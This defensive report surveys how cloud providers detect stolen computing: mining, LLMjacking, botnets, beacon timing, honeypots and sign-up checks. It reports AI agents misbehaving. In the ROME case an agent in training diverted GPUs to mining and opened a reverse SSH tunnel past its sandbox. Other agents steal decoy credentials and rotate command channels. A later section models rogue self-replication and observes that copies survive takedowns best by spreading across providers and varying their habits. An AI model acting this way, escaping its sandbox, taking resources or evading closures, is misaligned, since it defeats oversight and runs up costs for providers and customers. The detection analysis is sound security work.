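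For serverless functions, the main detector is GuardDuty's Lambda Protection, which can flag a function that contacts a known mining pool. If the pool is private, the customer may have to look for unusual changes in how often and how long functions run. If a function that normally finishes in half a second starts running for several minutes, the increase will at least be noticeable in the charges.

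The intruder created a function that anyone on the internet could call without a credential. AWS doesn't explain the function's purpose but lists it among the methods for keeping access. Revoking the stolen credential would not have stopped people from calling it. Creating the function and making it public both change the account, so the log records them by default. AWS recommends a policy that forbids such public functions.

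### What a day's delay costs

Many customers would first learn of the mining from a spending alert, which compares charges with a limit or with the usual amount. Suppose an intruder launches 20 GPU machines, the starting size of each machine group in the AWS campaign. At an assumed price of $20 an hour each, they would cost $400 an hour in total. Small GPU machines cost much less than that assumed price, and the largest cost more.

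If the alert runs once a day and the miners start just after it, they can run for 24 hours before the next one. A delay in the billing data or a weekend would add to that time.

| Time until shutdown | 20 machines | 200 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, after an alert about a pool | $100 | $1,000 |
| 24 hours, after a daily spending alert | $9,600 | $96,000 |
| 64 hours, from Friday at 6 pm to Monday at 10 am | $25,600 | $256,000 |

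The larger amounts are realistic, because Microsoft saw attacks that cost victims more than $300,000 in computing fees. The fleet of 200 would reach $300,000 after 75 hours.

A quota limits losses even when spending is checked only once a day, because an account that can launch only 20 GPU machines can't run up the costs in the right-hand column. Lowering the spending limit without checking more often doesn't help much. The AWS intruder set each group to grow to as many as 999 machines, but the accounts' quotas set the actual limit. Microsoft advises customers to reduce quotas they don't use.

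### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built ROME, a language model for agents, describes an AI agent that started mining cryptocurrency without any outsider's involvement, as far as the team could tell. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in a sandbox, the system scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

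Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about the team's training servers. Some were for attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had made the calls that led to the traffic, although none of its tasks included instructions to do so.

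The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it.

The team could tell from the alerts which servers were involved, when, and roughly what kind of traffic they were sending, but not whether a person, malware or the agent was responsible. To find that out, the team needed the agent's own logs, which it had because it was running the training. A provider with only the firewall's records would probably have treated the case as an ordinary intrusion, as the team did at first.

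Most of the other detectors, including sign-in checks, launch records and spending alerts, would probably have shown nothing unusual. ROME used no stolen credential and did not need new machines, and it ran on GPUs that the team was already paying for and expected to be busy. A sensor or memory scan might have recognised the mining software.

*Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent took these steps while pursuing another goal. The team's logs are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why, because the paper doesn't print the commands or explain how mining could have improved a score. The training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that installed a package with a hidden miner would also have started the mining through its own tool calls,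 a possibility the team doesn't discuss.

The account of the incident also leaves out facts that an investigator would want:

- the mining pool, the cryptocurrency and the owner of the wallet that received the proceeds
- who controlled the address at the other end of the tunnel
- how the traffic got past the sandbox system's own network rules
- how much GPU time the mining took
- whether the firewall blocked the traffic or only reported it
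- how long the mining had gone on before the first alert.

The case is solid evidence that a cloud firewall can detect an agent's misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the firewall detected it in time. The team responded by creating training examples in which the agent has similar opportunities to misbehave but acts safely.

### Stolen model access

A thief can also steal computing power without running any software on the victim's machines. Cloud providers run language models that customers pay to use, and anyone with the right credential can send prompts at a customer's expense. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim $46,000 a day in the worst case.

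Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes incidents that Mandiant investigated in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to its figures, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

Mining detectors can't detect theft of model access because there is no miner in the account and no connection to a pool. The evidence is unusual calls to models, and their cost. The earliest sign may be that someone has switched on a model service. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which the victim had never used the service before. Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. This is practical for a company that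 uses no models, but difficult for one where a new team tries one every week.

The next sign is an unusual number of calls. In one case an intruder made more than 500,000 in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. That would be an enormous jump for a small company. But a company whose own products make millions of calls a day might mistake it for a normal increase in traffic, so investigators there would have to look for an unfamiliar model, region or identity.

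One intruder made the last of these harder to spot by creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". A detector that learns each account's usual behavior has no history for an account that is minutes old. However, the project's total use still rises, and the log records each account's creation and deletion. The intruder also watched the provider's billing page to measure the cost to the victim.

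Many thieves resell the access. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes a service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers connect the service to the intruder who made the 500,000 calls and to nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. Buyers probably send prompts on many unrelated subjects, which would look odd under one company's credential, but the company can check only if it had already turned on prompt logging.

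A daily spending alert is even less adequate here than against miners, because a victim losing $100,000 a day could lose that much before the first alert arrives. At that rate, a $1 million bill would take ten days to build up, so in those cases either the charges rose much faster or nobody acted on the early warnings.

Sugue lists Google's other recommendations, which include spending caps, quotas for each model, and keys that work only with certain models. A cap that blocks further calls works even if nobody reads an alert. But it would also cut off the company's own chatbot if a successful advertisement brought in ten times the usual number of customers, so the company has to set the cap well above normal use and accept some loss.

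### Attackers' own models in breached clouds

Some intruders use stolen computing power to run open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported suspected activity by UNC6508, a group allegedly linked to China, which had installed such models in clouds it had broken into. According to SiliconANGLE, this kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring of commercial AI services.

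A company that sells access to a model can examine prompts and close an account that appears to be used to plan an attack, but it receives no data from a model running on a victim's machine. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, also notes that this reduces outside monitoring. Only the victim and its cloud provider are then in a position to notice the misuse.

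Pool lists and proof-of-work constants don't help detect a model running on stolen machines, and the model service has no calls to record. But a large model needs GPUs, and intruders often have to order them. In April, another intruder used a leaked access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to create GPU machines at a victim's expense. Morris adds in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the intruder set up AI services and then tried to get more GPU capacity. Detectors that look for a customer's first GPU machine, an unusual region or a sudden quota request work just as well against this as against mining. The model's files may also reveal it, since they are often many gigabytes and the machine has to download them from somewhere.

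Companies that already run their own models are harder to protect because an intruder may be able to use GPU machines the company has already ordered and paid for, and those machines normally run programs that answer prompts.

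## Detecting botnets and outbound attacks

A miner can earn money without touching anyone else's computer, but a botnet's purpose is to attack or deceive outsiders. Its operator needs machines, internet addresses to send traffic from, and a command-and-control channel for sending instructions and collecting results. Ordering new machines leaves the same launch records and quota errors as it does in mining. Using the addresses and the channel leaves evidence in network traffic, where most botnet detectors look.

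A hijacked machine has to find its control server, usually by looking up a domain name, and check in for instructions, often on a timer. When instructions arrive, it may scan the internet for vulnerable systems, flood a website with traffic or send spam. An AI agent attacking strangers from a cloud may do any of these things, but it doesn't need to do all of them.

### Known addresses and names

The simplest detector compares a machine's connections with a threat-intelligence list of addresses and domain names that researchers have linked to malware. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes two high-severity findings that do this, one by checking addresses in flow records and the other by checking names in DNS logs. The DNS check misses a program that contacts a numerical address directly, because the program makes no DNS query. The address check can miss a server that has moved to a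 new address, but the DNS check can still catch it if it kept its old name.

Researchers build part of these lists by scanning the internet for control servers. *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) describes data collected from more than 24,000 servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also pirate. The team recognised the servers by quirks in their responses, then downloaded the program that each server gives to machines it controls. Hu notes that the collection doesn't include properly hidden servers, so lists built this way cover careful operators less well.

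Some malware uses a formula to generate many domain names, any of which its operator can register, so that it doesn't depend on a single one. GuardDuty has one finding for known domains of this kind and another for domains that only look machine-generated. AWS also scores the reputation of domains with an internal system called Mithra, a neural network that uses a graph of 3.5 billion nodes. AWS says Mithra identified an average of 182,000 new malicious domains a day in 2024. A domain that is suspicious only because it is new or has few visitors produces a low-severity finding, since a new small business's website would fit the same description.

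### Scans, floods and spam

A machine that attacks others can also give itself away by its traffic pattern, even if every destination is new. GuardDuty looks for these patterns in flow records:

| Activity | What raises the finding | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Port sweep | Trying one port on a large number of public addresses | High |
| Port scan | Trying many ports on a remote machine in a short time | Medium |
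| Flood | Sending a large volume of traffic that resembles a denial-of-service attack | High |
| Spam | Using port 25, the traditional mail port, for the first time | Medium |
| Password guessing | Attacking another machine's remote-login service | High |

A company's own security scanner also tries many ports, so AWS suggests that customers suppress the port-scan finding for machines that run one. An intruder who takes over such a machine could then scan from it without raising that finding.

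The findings for spam, unusual ports and unusual amounts of traffic to one destination all depend on the machine's history, so they reveal little about a newly launched machine. Accounts that are only minutes old present the same problem. The findings that use flow records also don't cover IPv6, the newer form of internet address, and a finding may lack details of the machine if someone has already terminated it.

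An agent that attacks one company's website may produce none of these patterns. It can send a few hundred requests to a single address on the normal web port, and in a flow record this looks like a customer browsing the site.

GuardDuty covers serverless functions less thoroughly. AWS's *Lambda Protection finding types* lists seven findings. Five compare a function's connections with lists of known addresses, and two detect use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. None covers scanning, flooding or spam, so a function that scans strangers' systems raises no Lambda finding unless it also contacts a listed address or uses Tor. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Lambda Protection*, GuardDuty may later monitor DNS queries too.

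### Finding a timer in the traffic

Security staff call a program's regular check-in with its control server a beacon. Its timing can reveal it even if the traffic is encrypted and the server is on no list. Suppose three programs each contact an outside address at 12:00:00 and six more times in the next six minutes. (The times are invented.)

| | Fixed timer | Timer with random delay | Person browsing |
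|---|---|---|---|
| Later contacts (minutes:seconds) | 1:00, 2:01, 3:00, 4:00, 5:01, 6:00 | 0:41, 2:04, 2:59, 3:33, 4:51, 6:00 | 0:03, 0:08, 2:28, 2:30, 2:42, 6:00 |
| Intervals in seconds | 60, 61, 59, 60, 61, 59 | 41, 83, 55, 34, 78, 69 | 3, 5, 140, 2, 12, 198 |
| Mean interval | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 18 | 79 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 1% | 30% | 132% |
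| Bowley skewness | 0 | −0.14 | 0.92 |

The mean interval is the same for all three, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the intervals typically stray from the mean, clearly separates them. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) treats a low standard deviation as a sign of a beacon.

Attackers respond by adding a random delay, known as jitter. In the second column, the program waits between 30 and 90 seconds each time. A rule that flags anything under 10% would catch the fixed timer but miss this one. Raising the limit to 35% would catch both, but it would also flag more harmless programs that are fairly regular.

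The measure in the last row, Bowley skewness, is less affected by the delay. It is (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1), where Q1, Q2 and Q3 divide the sorted intervals into quarters. It is near zero if the intervals spread evenly around the middle, as they do when a program adds and subtracts random amounts. A person tends to click several times quickly and then pause, which produces a lopsided spread. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) explains that RITA, an open-source beacon detector, uses Bowley skewness as one of its measures, and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, considers a RITA score of 0.8 or more worth acting on in its guidance. Six intervals are too few for a reliable result, though, and one long network delay could change it considerably.

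A longer observation period helps more. Active Countermeasures' *Detecting Beacons With Jitter* points out that a program that waits 30 to 90 seconds between check-ins still makes about 60 an hour. If the delays are evenly distributed, the hourly count will usually be between 55 and 65. *MORTON* (2020), a detector for DNS traffic, also groups queries by the hour, which cancels up to 30 minutes of random variation. But the defender needs several hours of traffic to see the pattern, and an intruder may have finished by then.

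*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) described detecting connections with fully random timing as an open problem. Varonis' *The Jitter-Trap* (2025) partly addresses it by testing whether the intervals between connections are spread evenly between two limits, which can be a sign that a random-number generator set them. An attacker could defeat this test by copying the irregular intervals of a real person's browsing.

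False positives are a bigger obstacle. News pages, chat programs and market trackers also check for updates on a timer, and Varonis found fixed intervals in 8.25% of benign traffic and jitter-like intervals in another 3.95%. If those shares apply to sessions, about 1,220 of every 10,000 harmless sessions would look suspicious. Timing is therefore useful mainly alongside other evidence, such as a destination that no other machine in the company contacts.

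GuardDuty has no findings for virtual machines that are defined by regular timing, so a customer who wants timing-based detection has to run a separate tool. Timing-based detection may also be less useful against AI agents, because an agent that contacts its model after each step does so at intervals that depend on how long the steps take.

### What a provider learns from all its customers

A provider can compare traffic across millions of machines and run honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable systems. AWS runs tens of thousands of them in a network called MadPot. Customers have no reason to use a decoy, so almost anyone who tries to break into one is an attacker or a researcher.

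MadPot has recorded what appears to be an AI agent. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes a decoy server that offered fake tools, including one that supplied cloud credentials. The visitor chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions and tested the stolen credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways of copying data out, switching when one failed. AWS has moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, because of its speed and its handling of unfamiliar tools.

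An attack that short would be over before hourly beacon counts could show anything. It would also be over before most customers could benefit from MadPot's data, which AWS says takes up to 30 minutes to reach GuardDuty and AWS's firewall, though the data can still protect the next target.

AWS acts on some of this abuse without involving customers. In one case, MadPot traced the control servers of a botnet that was launching 15 to 20 denial-of-service attacks an hour, at about 800 million packets a second. AWS blocked those servers from its network so that hijacked machines inside its cloud could not receive commands to join the attacks.

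A related system, Sonaris, blocks people who scan AWS for weaknesses. It analyses summaries of more than 200 billion events a minute, together with MadPot's records. Before restricting suspicious traffic, it compares that traffic with models of normal use. AWS developed the first version after 2017, when attackers were searching for storage folders that customers had made public by mistake.

The published volumes are enormous:

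| Activity | Latest published figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with MadPot decoys | Nearly 2 billion a day | December 2026 |
| Blocked attempts to find vulnerable services on virtual machines | Nearly 2.7 trillion | Year to autumn 2024 |
| Blocked attempts to find public storage folders | More than 27 billion | Year to autumn 2024 |
| Malware infection attempts that AWS helped prevent | More than 4 million, on 315,000 virtual machines | Year to June 2025 |
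| Blocked scans for exposed access keys | 167 million a day | June 2025 |

These figures show that the systems operate on a huge scale, but not what share of attacks they catch, because nobody knows the total number of attacks. The counts also depend on how AWS defines an attempt. A single program can probe a million addresses in an afternoon, which could count as one attempt or a million.

MadPot's interaction totals mean little by themselves. SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* reported about 100 million interactions a day in 2023, of which AWS could classify only about 500,000 as malicious. Computer Weekly later reported 750 million a day. The rise to nearly 2 billion could reflect more attacks, more decoys or a few very active scanners. Traffic to independent honeypots also fluctuates. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase*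 shows recent traffic so heavy that earlier months are barely visible on the chart.

The best evidence that Sonaris works is a comparison between two groups of decoys, one protected by Sonaris and one not. In September 2024, the protected group received 83% fewer abuse attempts. This comparison is much more informative than a total because both groups were exposed to the same internet in the same month. However, it counts only attack types that MadPot can classify. It also measures attacks arriving at AWS machines, so it doesn't show how often AWS catches customers' machines attacking others or intruders signing in with valid credentials.

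AWS is cautious about blocking when a detection is ambiguous, because a mistaken block could disrupt legitimate customers. AWS says it never sees inside customers' workloads, so it bases some decisions on probabilities.

### Reports from outside

When a cloud machine attacks someone, the target may complain to the cloud provider. Providers publish contact addresses for abuse reports, and a good report includes the attacking IP address, the exact time and a log extract. The time is essential because providers reuse IP addresses. If one customer gives up an IP address at noon and another receives it at one o'clock, a report that gives only the date could lead the provider to blame the wrong customer.

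Abuse reports also cover accounts that attackers opened themselves and left without paid detectors, because the victims' logs still contain those accounts' addresses.

Some organisations look for signs of abuse before a victim complains. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily internet scans for 15 programs that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. On 23 November 2026, the scans found around 4,200 exposed copies. On most days, about 70% of the copies were ARTEX. According to Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, ARTEX agents also sent requests to MadPot decoys that autumn. Shadowserver includes the copies' addresses in free daily reports, which a provider could use to find the customers concerned.

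Companies use some of these programs to test their own systems, so an exposed copy doesn't prove an attack. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses running these programs contacted Shadowserver's honeypots, which is stronger evidence. The scans miss operators who keep the program's control page off the public internet, so there are probably more copies in use than the scans found.

### When there is no stable address to block

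Lists, blocks and abuse reports work best if an attacker keeps using the same address. Attackers can get around them by placing instructions on an ordinary web service. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) includes popular websites and social media among the places attackers may use. The hijacked machine reads a post or a shared file and carries out the instructions in it. It can also send back its results by uploading them to such a service.

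When an attacker posts instructions on a public site that many employees use, the customer's network log shows an encrypted connection to that site. A network monitor can't read the instructions unless the customer decrypts its own outgoing traffic. Blocking the site would stop the employees' work, and if the site's owner removes the post, the attacker can write another. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the security company Elastic, the agent kept moving its command channel between public services.

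Attackers can also hide the source of an attack by using residential proxy services, which relay traffic through home internet connections and can switch to a new one every few minutes. A victim who blocks an address may lock out a real household after the attacker has moved to another address, and the abuse report goes to the household's internet provider rather than to the cloud platform where the agent is running.

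Short-lived machines cause a similar problem inside the cloud. An operator can launch a machine, attack from it for ten minutes, delete it and start again elsewhere. By the time the machine's address reaches a blocklist, another customer may have it. People used these methods long before AI agents, but an agent can keep changing addresses and services without a person doing the tedious work.

### Limiting where machines can connect

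Defenders can instead list the destinations a machine may contact and have a firewall block everything else, including a control server that went online a minute ago. This suits the photograph-shrinking function, which needs access to only two storage folders.

A list of allowed sites suits a programmer's machine much less well. Programmers download components from many sites, and whenever they need a new one, the download is blocked and they have to ask whoever maintains the list to add it. A research agent that reads the open web can hardly work with such a list. Even a short list may leave a gap if it includes a site where anyone can post. The Hugging Face intruder also placed instructions in datasets on Hugging Face, which a company building AI products would probably have to allow.

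Few small companies restrict outgoing traffic this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a 90% chance that an attacker's command channel would work against a small or medium-sized company, with a plausible range of 80% to 100%. The estimate is a judgement made for a risk model rather than a measured success rate, but it is plausible for networks that allow almost all outgoing web traffic.

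AWS Network Firewall, a paid service, can block destinations that MadPot has linked to attackers. Customers decide whether to turn this blocking on, and it can include destinations that AWS would not block for everyone. It is less restrictive than a list of allowed sites and causes fewer interruptions, but it can't block an address that MadPot hasn't yet identified.

Another option is to let new connections through and flag them. Elastic recommends watching for AI programs and data-processing machines that contact unusual domains, especially just after encoding data or splitting it into pieces. Legitimate users keep working, but someone has to read the alerts. If 500 machines each contacted two new domains a day, and each alert took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 33 hours of work every day.

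To reduce that load, Elastic suggests considering the machine's role and which program started the connection, so that routine package downloads on a build server don't raise alerts. An alert that a payroll server has contacted a file-sharing site for the first time deserves a quick look, but the same alert is of little use for a research agent, because visiting unfamiliar sites is its job.

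## Checks when accounts are opened

When an abuser, or an AI agent working for one, opens its own account, the provider can't rely on the customer for alerts or complaints. The provider's first chance to refuse is at sign-up, when it has to decide how much computing power to give a stranger who hasn't done anything yet.

### What an applicant has to supply

The basic checks are more than a decade old. Bishop Fox's *CloudBots* (2014), a set of slides by the security researchers Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar, lists four: email confirmation, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), phone verification and credit cards. Some services also require an identity document and a selfie to match it.

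| Check | What it costs an automated applicant |
|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Almost nothing, because one domain can supply any number of addresses |
| CAPTCHA | A little computing, or a small fee to a person who solves it |
| Phone | A number that can receive a text, and a new one for each account if the provider refuses repeats |
| Payment card | A card that the bank accepts, whether real, prepaid or stolen |
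| Document and selfie | A convincing forgery, a stolen identity or a person willing to lend one |

These checks add expense or effort to opening each account, which matters far more to someone who wants ten thousand accounts than to someone who wants one. They can't show that an applicant is honest.

Whether the cost of passing these checks deters an applicant depends on what the account is worth to them, so a cost that deters cryptocurrency miners may not deter AI agents. In a hypothetical example, a free trial includes $200 of computing, and a phone number and card that pass the checks cost $20. If mining earns back a tenth of what the machines would cost to rent, a miner makes $20 from the trial, which only covers the cost of the number and card. An agent that needs the machines to run its own programs gets $200 of computing for the same $20.

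Providers can also score each application on evidence that the applicant doesn't knowingly supply. Ragan and Salazar recommend looking for recently registered email domains, sudden bursts of new accounts, unusual browser identifiers, and forms completed faster than a person could type. A payment check may also show whether the card's country matches that of the applicant's internet address, and whether the same card or device has appeared on a closed account. Providers can ask applicants with bad scores for another check instead of refusing them, so most honest customers never face the stricter checks.

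When a provider admits an abuser, a low starting quota limits the loss. If the first monthly bill goes unpaid, an account limited to $50 of computing a day costs the provider at most $1,500, while one limited to $5,000 a day could cost it $150,000. Large providers often give new accounts no GPU machines until the customer asks for them. They then raise the limits as the customer pays bills and uses the service normally, an approach known as graduated trust. An abuser can earn that trust by paying for a few months or can buy an established account, but both cost money.

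### Botnets built from free accounts

Ragan and Salazar studied sign-up checks to find out whether they could build a botnet without hijacking anybody's computer. They used free accounts and trials at companies that host other people's software. Their scripts generated email addresses, filled in the forms and opened the confirmation links. To avoid an obvious pattern, they copied the style of real usernames and spread the addresses over many domains.

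In their survey, 66% of the services asked only for email confirmation. Cloudmark's *Black Hat 2014* describes the goal as having a thousand trial accounts mine Litecoin, a cryptocurrency. Ragan told Dark Reading that the pair had gathered thousands of accounts. According to Dark Reading's *CloudBot*, they had shown that an email address alone can't prove an applicant is a unique human. They also copied the botnet to similar services at other companies so that no single provider could shut it down.

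The botnet became public because its builders presented it at security conferences. Their slides show heavy processor loads on many machines once mining began, so a provider that missed the sign-ups could have caught the accounts then.

A criminal group later did much the same on a larger scale. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes the operation, which Sysdig uncovered and named PURPLEURCHIN. The group had more than 130 container images on Docker Hub. It mined cryptocurrency on free computing time from GitHub, Heroku and other services that build or host software, and it regularly replaced its accounts.

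According to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, the PurpleUrchin group's activity went back to August 2019 and involved more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Unit 42 worked from 250 gigabytes of the group's container data and access logs. On GitHub, a container opened a browser and filled in the sign-up form. It then used ordinary image-editing software and one simple colour measurement to solve a CAPTCHA that asked for the picture of a spiral galaxy. A script read the confirmation code from a mailbox, and a second container used the new account to start mining cryptocurrency.

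The group also left bills unpaid, which suggests that it had used fake or stolen cards. One of the largest debts that Unit 42 found on an account was only $190, though it suspects that others were much larger. A billing clerk would have had little reason to investigate a single $190 debt. The pattern was visible only across accounts, which were opened in rapid succession and then used for nearly identical work.

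GitHub and Heroku had the sign-up records, but the operation had been running for about three years when Sysdig described it in October 2022. Outsiders got the evidence they needed from the container images. The operation continued after Sysdig's report, and its sign-ups on GitHub peaked the following month at three to five a minute. At four a minute, a group can open about 40,000 accounts in a week.

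Both operations used ordinary scripts. When a provider redesigns its form or changes its puzzle, a person has to rewrite the script. An AI agent still needs a phone number and a payment card, but it can read the new form and carry on, so changing the form is a much less useful defence.

### Tests of agents that try to get computing power

RepliBench (2025), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests skills that an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining its own computing power. The tasks include buying a machine from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks, in which a financial service verifies an applicant's identity. Others involve obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), copying an agent to a new machine and keeping access to that machine.

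The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages (getting money and computing power) and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

The published averages don't show how often agents passed the identity checks. The tasks are also simplified. A real provider can score the application, ask for another document or close the account days later. For such reasons, the institute judged that the models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, and it had seen none try to without being prompted. Those results are more than a year old, and agents have improved considerably since.

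*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a newer test in which agents copied themselves onto machines they had broken into. Sign-up checks played no part, so the results are weak evidence of how well those checks work.

### Could rogue copies outrun the closures?

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a scenario that such skills might lead to, which it calls rogue replication. An agent outside anyone's control earns money, honestly or by fraud, and spends it on computing power to run copies of itself, which do the same. The copies work in many separate groups, so shutting down one group doesn't expose the others. METR thought the agents would probably get through basic identity checks by using shell companies.

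Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the conditions for survival as two inequalities. The first is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C_op is its operating cost, including model use, tools, machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can pay its own way, but it still dies if the provider closes its only account. To outlast closures, it also needs

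$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

which means that new copies start faster than others shut them down.

Sign-up checks lower the left side of the second inequality, and detection raises the right side. Suppose each copy takes a certain time on average to open another account and start a new copy there, and each account lasts a certain time before the provider closes it. (The numbers are again invented.)

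| Time to start a new copy | Time until closure | What happens to the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | Doubles about every 14 days |
| 10 days | 5 days | Halves about every 7 days |
| 40 days | 20 days | Halves about every 28 days |

In the first row, the provider has weak sign-up checks and slow detection, and it can reverse the growth by improving either one. Even checks that every copy eventually passes are worthwhile if they slow the copies down enough.

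Average closure rates understate the risk to agents in one respect, because many accounts can be closed together. Copies of one agent are likely to fill in forms, name their machines and spend money in similar ways, and a provider that recognises the pattern can close all their accounts in one afternoon. Agents can best protect themselves by spreading over many providers and varying their habits. PURPLEURCHIN's operators did some of both.

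Money is a harder problem for the agents. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would pay for a small machine but not for a large model running day and night on GPUs. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, and on which the best agent completed 2.5% to a professional standard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) has since reported 41.3%. Honest income now looks far more plausible, although a freelancing site may run its own identity checks before paying anyone.

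GPU quotas don't stop agents that can run without a GPU. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a few text files of instructions and memory to a language model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can spread by copying the text files, and a cheap machine is enough to run it. But every copy depends on a model service, and the company that runs the service can cut off the copy's access.

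Model companies are also adding checks. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for a government-issued document and, in certain cases, a selfie. A rogue agent could avoid these checks by running an open-weight model, but then it would need GPUs again.

The best evidence on actual rogue agents comes from inside AI companies, where no sign-up check applies. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment without permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. A cloud provider knows less about its customers' agents than an AI company knows about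 its own, so an agent might last longer on a rented machine. METR expects more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A large population of agents seems unlikely to last on the big providers' GPU machines because of quotas, bills and shared habits. Small agents on cheap machines at many minor providers would be harder to eliminate.

### Accounts made for agents

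While some companies are tightening their checks, others are removing them so that honest customers' agents can work unattended. Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and serverless functions for its customers, announced in April that agents could open accounts, buy domain names and start paid subscriptions. The user first signs in to Stripe, a payments company, which vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then creates the account and gives the agent a credential. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, and the agent receives a payment token instead of the card number.

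By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. This works like a starting quota, and it protects the customer from an overreaching agent as well as the provider from a fraudulent one. Customers who raise the limit can set budget alerts, but these don't stop the spending. InfoQ (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison complaining that Cloudflare still had no hard billing caps for its functions.

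Cloudflare went further with temporary accounts, which need no sign-up. An agent runs one command and gets an account, which Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless a person signs in and claims it permanently. The command-line tool displays a notice that continuing means accepting the terms, so nobody has to read them. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque argue in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working in the background gets stuck at a form built for people and may deploy its program elsewhere. A provider with strict checks may therefore lose business to one without them.

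In place of identity, Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists these limits:

- a proof-of-work check, which makes the applicant's computer solve a puzzle before Cloudflare creates the account
- a cap on how quickly anyone can create temporary accounts
- a short list of permitted products, including one database of up to 100 megabytes and up to 1,000 website files
- further abuse checks that Cloudflare doesn't describe.

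These limits make the accounts nearly useless for mining. They do less to prevent attacks that need little computing, because 1,000 files are more than enough for a fake login page, and the visitor to AWS's decoy server finished its 94 actions in under 13 minutes. If a victim reports the web address after the account has expired, Cloudflare has to rely on its own records of who created the account. Those may contain little more than an IP address.

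Paying with cryptocurrency removes another check. A card payment shows that a bank has dealt with the cardholder, but anyone who holds the right key can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and say that some newer cloud companies rent out machines this way. They also mention x402 and Google's AP2, payment systems that could let a program pay without a person approving each purchase. A seller that accepts cryptocurrency can still ask for a name or a document, but it has to do so itself.

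PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reports that Cloudflare added tools in August to help agents on its platform make purchases. An agent's identity is useful to an investigator only if it leads to someone who can be held responsible for the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for this purpose. A company would record which legal person is responsible for an agent, which model and tools it uses, how much it may spend, and how to revoke its authority. It would also keep evidence linking each action to an instruction. Stripe's arrangement provides the person and the spending limit, but a temporary account has no verified person behind it until somebody claims it.

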